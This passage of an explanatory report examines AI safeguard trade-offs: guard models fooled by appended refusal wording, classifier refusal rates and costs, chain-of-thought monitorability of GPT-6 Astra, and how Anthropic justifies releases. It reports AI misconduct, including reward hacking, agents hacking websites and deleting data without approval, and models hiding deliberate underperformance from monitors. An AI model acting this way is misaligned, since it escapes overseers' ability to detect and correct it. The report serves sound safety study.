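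Automatic judges can also rate a harmful answer as safe because it contains refusal wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang et al., 2026) studied guard models, which are classifiers trained to spot harmful text. Adding refusal wording to harmful answers, without removing the harmful content, changed the verdict from harmful to harmless for an average of 16% of the answers across seven guards. The rate was highest for WildGuard-7B, at 38%, compared with under 1% when the researchers added other sentences instead.

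The likely cause is the training data. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labeled "unharmful", so a guard can learn that refusal wording is enough to make an answer safe. Two guards trained on more varied safe answers were much harder to fool. A developer that uses a vulnerable guard as a judge will underreport harmful compliance, and one that uses it as a filter will let some harmful answers through. The judges in the audit also disagreed about this kind of answer, which attaches a disclaimer to harmful help.

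### What production filters cost

Anthropic's papers give unusually detailed figures for filters on a commercial system. Its first prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of attempts to break it, but refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. An improved version with the same list of forbidden subjects refused about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues then built a filter for chemical weapons alone, which raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the work, reports that the filter cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, and that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. The sample was 5,000 conversations, so the rise amounts to about 19 more refusals.

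Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, so the small average understates how often people with good reasons to ask them were blocked. Fable 5's refusals were also uneven in *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a chemistry benchmark, where they fell overwhelmingly on questions about biologics, which are medicines made from large biological molecules.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage design that reduces the computation needed. The first classifier uses little computation to check every exchange, and passes suspicious ones to a second classifier that uses more. Because a flag from the first stage leads to a second check, not a refusal, that stage can wrongly flag many exchanges without bothering users. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reuses calculations the model has already made,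 and it passed on about 5.5% of traffic.

The paper compares four systems. "Weaknesses" are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing cost relative to the oldest | Weaknesses found per 1,000 attack attempts | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.0187 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| Single classifier that reads request and answer together | 150% | 0.0089 (2 found) | 0.038% |
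| Two-stage | 27.8% | 0.0088 (5 found) | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 (1 found) | 0.050% |

The two-stage system beats both systems above it on every measure. The final version uses much less compute still, but refuses about 140 more requests per million than the two-stage system, so both are on the Pareto frontier. Cunningham and colleagues consider the final version the best trade-off, and its low compute use is a good reason to prefer it. Its security advantage is less certain because it rests on a single discovery. If the attackers had found one more weakness, the final version's rate would have been 0.010, worse than the two-stage system's.

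The reported improvement in refusals also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper's small sample. In the new comparison, the previous-generation system refused only 0.073% of real requests, and the drop from that rate to 0.05% is about a third.

Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of "harmless queries", while the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, or 500 per million. If 100 queries in a million were malicious and the filter caught them all, a fifth of the refusals would be correct.

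Safeguards also use computing power that could otherwise serve customers. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every request with a second model as capable as the first could double the cost. Cyberattack requests are hard to filter accurately because they resemble defensive security work and, to a lesser extent, ordinary programming. The researchers combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and fast model, and used Flash only when the probe was unsure. The combination made fewer errors on their tests than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, but it did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to it.

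Part of the cost of running a safeguard comes from the hardware. Manohararajah and Thangarasa (2026), in *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token*, measured a small model of the kind that screens prompts and answers. For each word or piece of a word the model wrote, a current Nvidia chip used between 391 and 1,120 times the energy that the arithmetic alone requires, depending on how many users shared the chip. Manohararajah and Thangarasa work for a company designing a chip for this kind of task, so they have a reason to stress the waste.

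### What a developer would have to publish

An outsider who wanted to reconstruct the choice of a filter and its setting would need at least the following:

1. Both error rates at several thresholds around the chosen one, for every filter the developer seriously considered. The comparison by Cunningham and colleagues covers four designs but gives each at only one setting.
2. A description of the test prompts and of who judged the answers, with results from a second judge. The prompts should include ambiguous requests in several wordings.
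3. The share of real requests and of users that the filter blocks, by broad field of work. A figure for all traffic would hide the extra cost to chemists.
4. The same measurements with the filter switched off, and the computing cost and delay that it adds.
5. The rule that selected the threshold, including any limits or weights.
6. The versions of the model and the filter, with new measurements after an update to either.
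7. An estimate of how many requests are malicious.

The estimate of malicious requests is the hardest item to supply, and the best a developer can do is publish a range. A developer can have people check a random sample of flagged requests to estimate how many flags are correct, but the attacks that the filter misses are nearly impossible to count by sampling. At the strict setting in the worked example, the filter lets through about 990,000 requests, only one of them malicious, and a reviewer who read 10,000 of those would almost certainly not see it.

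The same choice of setting can imply different judgments about harm, depending on how many requests are malicious. With 100 malicious requests in a million, choosing the medium setting implies that a missed attack is between 22 and 1,000 times as bad as a blocked harmless request. With 1,000 malicious requests, the same choice implies a figure between about 2 and 100. An outsider who thinks a missed attack is 500 times as bad as a block would accept the medium setting in the first case but want the strict one in the second.

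## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning open to monitoring?

Besides filtering what users ask for and what a model answers, developers watch for misconduct by the model itself, such as cheating on a task or deleting files without permission. Much of their evidence comes from the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model's monitorability is how well an overseer can detect its behaviour or intentions from its written reasoning, actions or internal activity. Some ways of making a model more capable or cheaper to run also make its reasoning less informative, so a developer that wants to keep the reasoning informative may have to accept a less capable model or higher running costs.

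### Why overseers read the reasoning

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to the working a person jots down for a hard maths problem. The model writes an intermediate result, then uses it as input for the next step. On a long problem, some of the reasoning therefore has to appear as text that a person or another model can read.

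In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had one model read another's reasoning to catch reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). This could work far better than watching actions and answers alone, even when the monitor was the weaker model. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigators also relied heavily on written reasoning, according to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, quotes his account.

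The reasoning is useful partly because developers try not to train it directly. If a developer rewards only the result of a task, the model gains nothing by making its reasoning look good. If the developer also penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning while behaving as badly as before. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company has tried to keep to a rule of not supervising the reasoning. When OpenAI launched o1-preview, an early reasoning model, it also hid the raw reasoning from users, mainly to protect it from pressure to look good and secondarily to stop rivals from training on it.

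Hiding the text of a model's reasoning makes it harder for outsiders to check. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares how much of this text three companies show. OpenAI gives customers only summaries, while Anthropic has settings for the raw text, a summary or nothing. Google shows the full text in its own console but not to customers' software. Even invited testers can lack access. Apollo Research evaluated OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release but could not compare it with the previous model on one measure, because Apollo had never seen the previous model's reasoning.

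### Why the reasoning is becoming less informative

In September 2026 Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". He gave three reasons:

- Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the line around the reasoning it wants to leave alone.
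- Models are getting better at reasoning about, and manipulating, their own reasoning.
- Better pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of data, makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning at all.

Customers want models that answer well without a long wait and agents that use tools, so a developer can't simply undo these changes. Pachocki thinks the problems may be solvable, and OpenAI is working on monitors that also read a model's internal activity. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose signatories included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. To follow that advice, a developer has to measure the effect.

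### How researchers measure monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 test environments. In each, a second model acts as the monitor and tries to predict something about what the tested model did. There are three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the task, such as adding a hint, and ask whether the monitor can tell that the change influenced the answer.
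- Process tests use problems with only a few valid solutions, and ask which one the model followed.
- Outcome-property tests ask the monitor to predict something that researchers can check independently, such as whether the model's code cheats.

The main score, g-mean², is the product of two rates, as *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) sets out:

g-mean² = true-positive rate × true-negative rate

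A monitor that catches 80% of the cases with the property and correctly clears 90% of the others scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 because it clears none of the cases without the property. A monitor that flags at random with probability p scores p(1 − p), which is at most 0.25, so a score around 0.25 may be no better than guessing.

As with filters, a monitor with a high score can still raise mostly false alarms when misconduct is rare. The score also depends on how capable the monitor is, since a smarter one can extract more from the same text. Comparing two generations of models fairly therefore requires using the same monitor for both.

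Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) offer a simpler check in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. A model grades whether a person can follow the reasoning (legibility) and whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output (coverage). They intend developers to use the check to track the effect of design decisions, alongside tests of models that are trying to avoid detection.

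A third measure, controllability, is how often a model can follow an instruction about its own reasoning, such as avoiding a certain word. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model can't easily disguise its reasoning. OpenAI first reported controllability in a system card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which followed such instructions only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*. But controllability is an imperfect stand-in for monitorability. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared the two across 12 models and found that their relationship depended on the instruction and the monitorability test used.

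None of these scores proves that the written reasoning caused the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) reports one study where a monitor failed even though causal evidence showed that the reasoning influenced the answer, and another where a monitor succeeded though nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful.

### The monitorability tax

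OpenAI found that models that reason for longer are usually easier to monitor. Developers may therefore be able to improve monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length.

To test this, the researchers trained a family of models, the largest using about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. They gave all of them further training on the same maths, science and coding tasks. They then ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort and compared monitorability between models that were equally capable, judged by their average pass rate on three standard benchmarks. In general, a smaller model at higher effort could match a larger one at low effort and was easier to monitor, but it used more computing power to answer. OpenAI calls this extra computing power a monitorability tax.

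These invented figures show how a developer could calculate it:

| Option | Tasks solved | g-mean² | Computing cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, low effort | 70% | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| Large model, higher effort | 74% | 0.55 | 1.6 |
| Smaller model, high effort | 70% | 0.65 | 1.6 |

The smaller model solves as many tasks as the large model at low effort and is easier to monitor, but it takes 60% more computing to run. If the developer was willing to use that much computing anyway, the relevant comparison is with the large model at higher effort, and the developer gives up four percentage points of capability for monitorability. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra computing and the lost capability, so a published figure means little unless the developer states which comparison it made.

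OpenAI trained each model in the experiment only once, so chance may explain why the medium-sized one was well off the trend. The capability tests resembled the training tasks, so the tax could differ on unfamiliar work. The researchers also left out waiting time, which matters a lot to customers. If Claude follows the same pattern as OpenAI's models, Anthropic also gave monitors less to read when it lowered Claude Code's default effort to shorten waits.

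Developers may be able to get the same benefit while giving up less. OpenAI had some success asking a model follow-up questions about what it had just done and monitoring the reasoning behind its replies. This requires extra computation only when someone wants a closer look. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an additional training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's own output, without using a monitor's verdicts. This stage improved monitorability in all three models whose reasoning had deliberately been made less informative.

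### What OpenAI measured in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and disclosed that it was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures monitorability with a score called g-mean², for monitors that see only the model's reasoning, only its actions and answers, or everything. Astra scored lower than Sol at most reasoning lengths when monitors saw only the reasoning, and generally lower when they saw everything. It scored higher when they saw only actions and answers, though OpenAI attributes part of that gain to flaws in the tests.

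The size of the drop depends on how the two models are compared. The gap in reasoning-only scores narrowed when OpenAI compared long chains of thought of equal length. But customers choose an effort level rather than a length, and with both models at medium effort, Astra's reasoning was much shorter and scored lower on almost every test.

OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also measured abilities that could make monitoring fail:

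| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability, reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controllability (AISI) | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem solved half the time with no written reasoning (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Deliberate wrong answers caught from the reasoning, after an instruction to hide them (OpenAI) | Nearly 100% | Under 11% |

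Based on the last result, OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra covertly underperforming on tests. In one sabotage test, however, a specialised monitor that saw both reasoning and actions caught nearly every attempt. Astra also could not hide side tasks that needed long reasoning. AISI had limited time, did not test whether Astra actually evades monitors, and warned that the model might have seen some of the maths problems in training.

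OpenAI released the model anyway because its tests showed Astra to be better behaved. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks, the company's monitor raised 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that some of the evidence for good behaviour depends on reading the model's reasoning. Suppose the monitor caught 90% of Sol's serious misconduct but only 45% of Astra's. The true totals would be about 81 for Sol and 76 for Astra, and nearly all of the improvement would disappear. Such a large drop in the monitor's detection rate is unlikely here, since OpenAI's production monitor also reads actions, and the company's examples of serious misconduct, such as deleting cloud data without approval, are visible in actions. The objection is stronger for subtle misconduct like deliberate underperformance.

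### The dispute over the cause

Shortly before the launch, news reports revealed that part of Astra used recurrent depth, also known as a looped transformer. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that safety experts feared it would hasten the loss of readable reasoning. Raschka, who thought the reaction overblown, explains the method with a smaller model, Nanbeige, which runs its 22 layers twice, so it works like a 44-layer model without storing twice the weights. A developer gets more capability from a model of the same size, but the model can also do more computation between one written token and the next.

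The system card's monitorability section mentions architectural changes but does not describe them. Pachocki responded to the reports within hours, saying that the depth of computation in OpenAI's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This reassured some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, wrote that the design was less bad than he had assumed.

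The amount of looping seems to matter more than whether a model loops at all. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang, 2026) tested whether a small looped model's reasoning still revealed the influence of a suggested answer that the model had been told not to mention. When the number of loops doubled from four to eight, the monitorability score fell from 77.9% to 41.8% on logic questions and from 40.8% to 23.6% on science questions, but five of the eight tasks showed little change. Looped models were not systematically harder to monitor than ordinary models of similar size or depth. The tested models were tiny compared with Astra, and the researchers could vary the number of loops in only one model family.

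OpenAI said it was quite confident that architecture had not caused the rise in controllability, and fairly confident that it had put no significant direct training pressure on the reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* replies that the decline is too large for capability gains alone to explain. Its author expected Astra to handle five-to-nine-minute maths problems without written reasoning, not 30-minute ones. The commentary also notes that OpenAI had not discussed changes in pretraining data. It adds that reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, made reasoning more controllable in Astra, although OpenAI's research in March had found the opposite effect.

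Two months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) provided part of the missing explanation. Better pretraining and some architectural changes make a model better at solving problems without written reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as they scale. The architectural finding is compatible with the system card, whose denial was about controllability, but it doesn't establish how much Astra's design added to the model's unwritten reasoning.

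### What a useful disclosure would contain

Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argues that advances in capability must not reduce scrutability. *Astra is hard to monitor* is less absolute and would weigh how much a technique improves a model against how much it reduces monitorability. Outsiders can help make that judgment only if they know both amounts.

They would first need scores for each generation of models, from the same tests and the same monitor. The scores should be given both at equal lengths of reasoning and at the default effort setting, because Astra's scores differ quite a lot between the two. They would also need results for each test, since an average can hide a fall in the score for the most dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's card provides much of this for Astra and Sol. Other developers can use OpenAI's public tests, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does.

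Next, the developer would name the design choices that changed monitorability and report the effect of each. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) is a good example. It runs the tests on DiffusionGemma and on Gemma, its more conventional relative, and finds similar monitorability. For architecture, a developer could publish the opaque serial depth, roughly the longest chain of computation that a model can perform without writing anything readable. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* points out that this can be determined before training, when the design is still easy to change. Pachocki's "within a factor of two" was a rough version of such a figure.

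It is hardest to find out what a developer would give up by choosing the more monitorable alternative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges a "significant compute cost" for monitoring Astra's use of tools, but gives no amount. The card's monitorability section does not estimate what OpenAI would give up by using a version of Astra with less looping, or a smaller model that reasons for longer. In that section, OpenAI promises not to accept further decline "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model is aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders cannot tell whether a later model has crossed it.

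Joshua Achiam of OpenAI argued during the Astra dispute that disclosing technical methods helps frontier capabilities spread, and that only an extraordinary public interest should justify it. The concern is reasonable, because rivals learn that recurrent depth works at scale just from hearing that a leading model uses it, and a table of exactly how much each change saved would show them where to invest.

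But developers can publish a monitorability score and a depth figure without releasing the raw reasoning that rivals might train on. The score shows how a model behaves on a test but not how to build it, and the depth figure reveals far less than a design would. Secrecy also carries a risk. Pachocki disclosed Astra's approximate depth because he feared that "confused reporting" would start a race into unmonitorability, with other companies abandoning readable reasoning because they believed OpenAI already had. For details that would help competitors, the policy commentator Dean W. Ball proposes legally required audits, in which independent experts examine architectural decisions and report their candid views to the government and the public.

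## How do developers explain their decisions to release?

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) found that none of the ten model cards they studied discussed trade-offs, although AI ethics guidelines call for developers to explain them. They compared the cards with 26 guidelines, consisting of 25 papers drawn at random from five academic databases and a European Commission checklist. They also examined three earlier studies of model cards and three templates for documenting AI. From this material they compiled 43 requirements and recorded which documents covered each one. All ten cards described the model's data and test results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and only one explained measures for making it safer.

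The sample represents frontier models poorly. Half the cards came from a group of 22 that earlier studies had praised, and half from the 30 top trending models on Hugging Face in early 2025. The sample included cards for OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper and the open model Falcon-180B, but no system card for Claude, GPT or Gemini. It is also so small that, even if a quarter of the cards in both groups had discussed trade-offs, a random draw would have included none of them about one time in twenty.

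System cards for frontier models can be long. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview ran to 244 pages, according to *The Deferral Trap*, by DGI at the University of Maryland. But a long account of one model's tests may not explain why the company chose one plan over another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, notes that Anthropic's risk reports go further than system cards because they assess overall and marginal risk. Anthropic has also promised that these reports will explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, which is perhaps the most explicit written promise of its kind.

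### What Anthropic promises to explain

The promise is in version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect in July 2026. Under it, Anthropic must include the following in each risk report:

- The threat models, which are specific ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. At a minimum, Anthropic must cover help for people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons, help for well-resourced teams to make new ones, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research at a pace that could threaten international security.
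- Evidence about each model's capabilities and behaviour, including test results.
- The safeguards in place and how well they work.
- The risk that remains under each threat model after those safeguards, and an overall assessment.
- A risk-benefit determination, in which Anthropic explains whether it believes the benefits justify the risks, and why.
- A review of what has changed since the last report, including any safeguards that the company did not apply as described.

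Anthropic may remove passages for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons, but it has to disclose that each redaction exists.

A report that met all these requirements would still fall short of the five-item test. It would give a reason for the decision, and the policy already names who makes it. But the required evidence is mostly about danger. Anthropic does not have to measure benefits, count the harmless requests that its safeguards block, give margins of error, or describe the options it rejected.

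Leaving out the rejected options is a serious gap, because a plan can pass a risk-benefit test and still be the wrong choice. Suppose a developer could release a model today, with benefits worth 100 and expected harm worth 20, or wait a month for a better filter, with benefits worth 95 and expected harm worth 5. Immediate release has a net benefit of 80, so the developer could truthfully report that its benefits justify its risks. But waiting has a net benefit of 90, and readers can't tell that it was the better choice unless they know it was an option.

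### Justifying a release by marginal risk

A developer can also defend a release by arguing that its marginal risk is low, as Anthropic did over the flaw in Fable 5. This can be a good argument, because if an attacker can get the same help from a rival's model, withholding the developer's model leaves ordinary users worse off without protecting anyone.

But every developer can make the same argument at once. Suppose five companies have equally capable models and equally weak safeguards, and there is a 2% chance each year that somebody uses one of the models to cause a disaster. If one company withdraws its model, the attacker switches to another and the risk stays at 2%. Each company can therefore correctly conclude that its marginal risk is zero, even though the risk would disappear if all five withdrew their models. The argument gives each company a reason not to stop alone, but it doesn't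 make the 2% risk acceptable.

The choice of baseline also matters. Anthropic's baseline for Fable 5 included its own Opus 4.8. If a company counts its earlier models as part of the existing danger, each release in a series can add very little while the total grows a lot.

Anthropic's policy partly addresses these problems. If the company judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must publish extra analysis of how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how that comparison affected its assessment, and the benefits of keeping existing models or building better ones. It must also report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. This last requirement fits the five-company example, because only a constraint that binds all the companies can remove the 2%.

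A report that relies heavily on marginal risk also needs approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. However, Anthropic itself judges whether industry-wide risk is high, and if it decides the risk is not high, it can compare itself with rivals without publishing the extra analysis.

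### Inside the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long and covers the company's models as of 15 July. According to a security practitioner's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), two of the four threat models moved up in severity, though neither rose above "low". The risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose behaviour conflicts with its developer's intentions, went from "very low" to "low".

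Anthropic attributes that change to greater uncertainty after incidents in its cybersecurity tests. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation, and that they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed old records after similar events at OpenAI.

To assess misalignment, Anthropic breaks the risk into parts:

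risk = probability of the misalignment × expected harm if it occurs × share of that harm left unprevented

It applies this formula to known misalignment, unknown misalignment that would appear in many situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular ones, then adds the three to get the total risk. But Anthropic describes the quantities in words, so nobody can multiply them to check the rating. For example, it considers severe misalignment across many situations "very unlikely" and thinks safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. thezvi calls the formula an accounting identity, which is true by definition but not obviously useful if nobody can measure its parts.

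Much of the argument depends on the claim that Claude models probably can't do much harm covertly. Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. The evidence comes largely from tests in which models struggled to hide their reasoning or actions, but a model that was good at hiding them might also hide that ability from the testers. The report also discloses that Anthropic mistakenly exposed the models' written reasoning to the system that scores answers during training, in an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Fable 5. Anthropic believes this made Mythos Preview harder to monitor.

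Anthropic does give numbers for new biological weapons. It divides a catastrophe into three steps and estimates each one. The bottom row of the table shows the product of the three estimates.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A particular group or state seriously tries to develop such a weapon | 1% | 10% |
| The attempt succeeds | 1% | 10% |
| Somebody releases the weapon within a decade, deliberately or not | 5% | 20% |
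| All three happen | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 500 |

Anthropic treats a total risk of 1 in 50 per decade as at the high end and cites other estimates as low as 1 in 20,000. Both figures are exactly ten times the corresponding products in the table, which would fit ten such groups or states, though thezvi asks how many the report assumes. thezvi also considers the estimate for the last step far too low, especially for accidental release.

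This range is so wide that the risk is difficult to compare with any benefits. Anthropic estimates that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it expects a new biological weapon to do at least ten times as much harm as Covid. If, for illustration, Claude raised the risk of such an attack by a tenth, the expected harm would be tens of billions of dollars a year at the high end of Anthropic's range and 400 times less at the low end. A benefit worth a billion dollars a year would outweigh the harm at the low end but not at the high end.

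### What Anthropic counts as benefits

The report argues for the benefits of Anthropic existing as a frontier company, not the benefits of any particular release. According to thezvi's summary, Anthropic cites its cautious handling of Mythos Preview, refusal to allow certain military and surveillance uses, support for some safety laws, research, openness about risks, strong safeguards, and programmes that put Claude to beneficial use. None of the benefits in that summary is quantified. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its models pass a "societal cost-benefit test".

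thezvi finds some merit in the list but adds that Anthropic obviously cannot be objective about itself. There is also a risk of double counting. Safeguards reduce the remaining risk, so if Anthropic uses them to justify a low risk rating and then adds them to the benefits, it counts the same protection twice. Setting a good example, meanwhile, is valuable mainly if other developers would otherwise behave worse, so this part of the case is really an argument from marginal risk.

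Anthropic also describes how its work speeds up AI development elsewhere. Rivals train on Claude's answers or use Claude in their own research, Anthropic's discoveries spread, and its success attracts investment to the field. This is a drawback for a company that thinks society is unprepared for more powerful AI. Readers can therefore see considerations on both sides, but not how much weight Anthropic gives each.

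The case for benefits also can't settle most questions about a release. Even if Anthropic is right that the world is better off with the company in it, it could still have released Fable 5 a month too early or with the wrong biology filter. The required threat models also leave out cyberattacks, although cybersecurity was central to the decisions about both Mythos Preview and Fable 5. thezvi understands the argument that a cyberattack alone might not be catastrophic enough to qualify, but thinks Anthropic needs to deal with the risk in practice.

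Other documents describe some drawbacks of the safeguards. Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.'s Direst Risks* (2026) quotes an essay in which Amodei wrote that the classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. Anthropic's Public Benefit Report, published in October 2026, acknowledges in a passage quoted in Davis's *The Technical Problems of AI Safety are Solved* that safeguards sometimes block defenders and researchers doing beneficial work. Verified users can apply for fewer restrictions, but a review can take weeks, and the programmes are not available on every plan. An outsider who wanted to weigh the benefits and drawbacks of the biology classifiers would have to combine the risk report, the Public Benefit Report and the essay, and would still lack a figure for the useful work the classifiers prevent.

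### Choices that Anthropic explained better

The August report gives more detail about a training mistake. While training the model behind Fable 5, Anthropic used examples of bad behaviour to teach the model to report its own misconduct. Because of a bug, the model also learned to imitate the behaviour. At that stage, it was about twice as likely as Mythos Preview had been at a similar point to continue a harmful answer that someone else had started. Fixing the bug largely corrected the problem, so Anthropic could have continued training, but it restarted from a point before the mistake.

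Here an outsider can see both options, a measured effect and the reason for the choice, which was caution, but not how much time and computing power the restart took. thezvi thinks Anthropic should treat such a restart as the obvious thing to do, not as unusually cautious. That is surely right if the restart took little time and computing power.

Anthropic also explained a choice between two safety projects in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. In May 2026 it postponed the first phase of ambitious security research from 15 May to 30 September because it believed the resources would do more for safety if moved to another goal, "Leveling up across the board". Readers can see what was delayed, for how long and why, but they cannot check Anthropic's estimate of the benefit.

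By contrast, the reasons for withholding a model can be unclear. The August report revealed an internal model, Model 2, that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it has no current plans to release the model externally. thezvi could only speculate that the model may be too specialised, too dangerous, or too likely to speed up competitors.

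The required review of past practice has already exposed an error in an earlier assessment. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons did not run on some traffic from contractors who rated the models' answers. About 50,000 people took part in the unfiltered exchanges. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. Anthropic published its first risk report in February 2026, during the gap, and revised that report's verdict in August. Anthropic may have been sincere in February, but it was wrong about where its safeguards were working. Outside reviewers can also find weaknesses. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found some in the February report's reasoning on automated research.

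### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Before February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Version 3 removed that commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised the company for abandoning its unilateral commitment to slow or stop when it could not give enough assurance of safety.

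Amodei replied to Calvin with examples of restraint, including the delay to Mythos and the very strict biology filters. thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions cost the company a lot. But outsiders can't infer from them when Anthropic would stop in future. The old pledge was meant to make that clear.

Anthropic's main defence is its collective-action argument, that pausing alone could leave the least careful developers in the lead. It says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. Its promises now depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has a model that can automate AI research, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all the competitors with such models can make that case, Anthropic will match or exceed their safeguards,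 delaying again if necessary.

This leaves out the situation that worries Anthropic most, in which a close rival has weak safeguards. The policy requires no delay there, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing even in cases its promises don't cover. The collective-action argument is a reasonable objection to an automatic pause in that situation, but a much weaker objection to explaining the decision, because a company can keep up with its rivals and still publish what it would have done if they had agreed to slow down.

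Anthropic comes close to doing this in one part of the policy. A table sets out the company's own plans beside the protections it recommends for the whole industry, showing which recommendations Anthropic will not promise to meet alone. For example, it recommends that models that can automate research have security at roughly level 4 on a scale from the research organisation RAND, to keep even states from stealing them. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only ambitious research projects aimed at that kind of security. thezvi reports that the company's current protections still treat attacks by nation-states as out of scope. Outsiders can see this gap, but not how much risk it adds or what it would take to close it.

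### How other developers compare

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) concludes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped promises to pause, as Anthropic has. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks. For the summer edition, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June.

| Developer | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | A gap in how it controls or explains decisions |
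|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B+ | Risk thresholds are in words, not numbers |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C+ | B- | Leaders can override the Safety Advisory Group |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | B- | Unclear which internal body could halt a release without executives' agreement |
| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | C- | D+ | No established mechanism for auditing its framework |
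| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | D | D | No procedure links a crossed risk threshold to a release decision |

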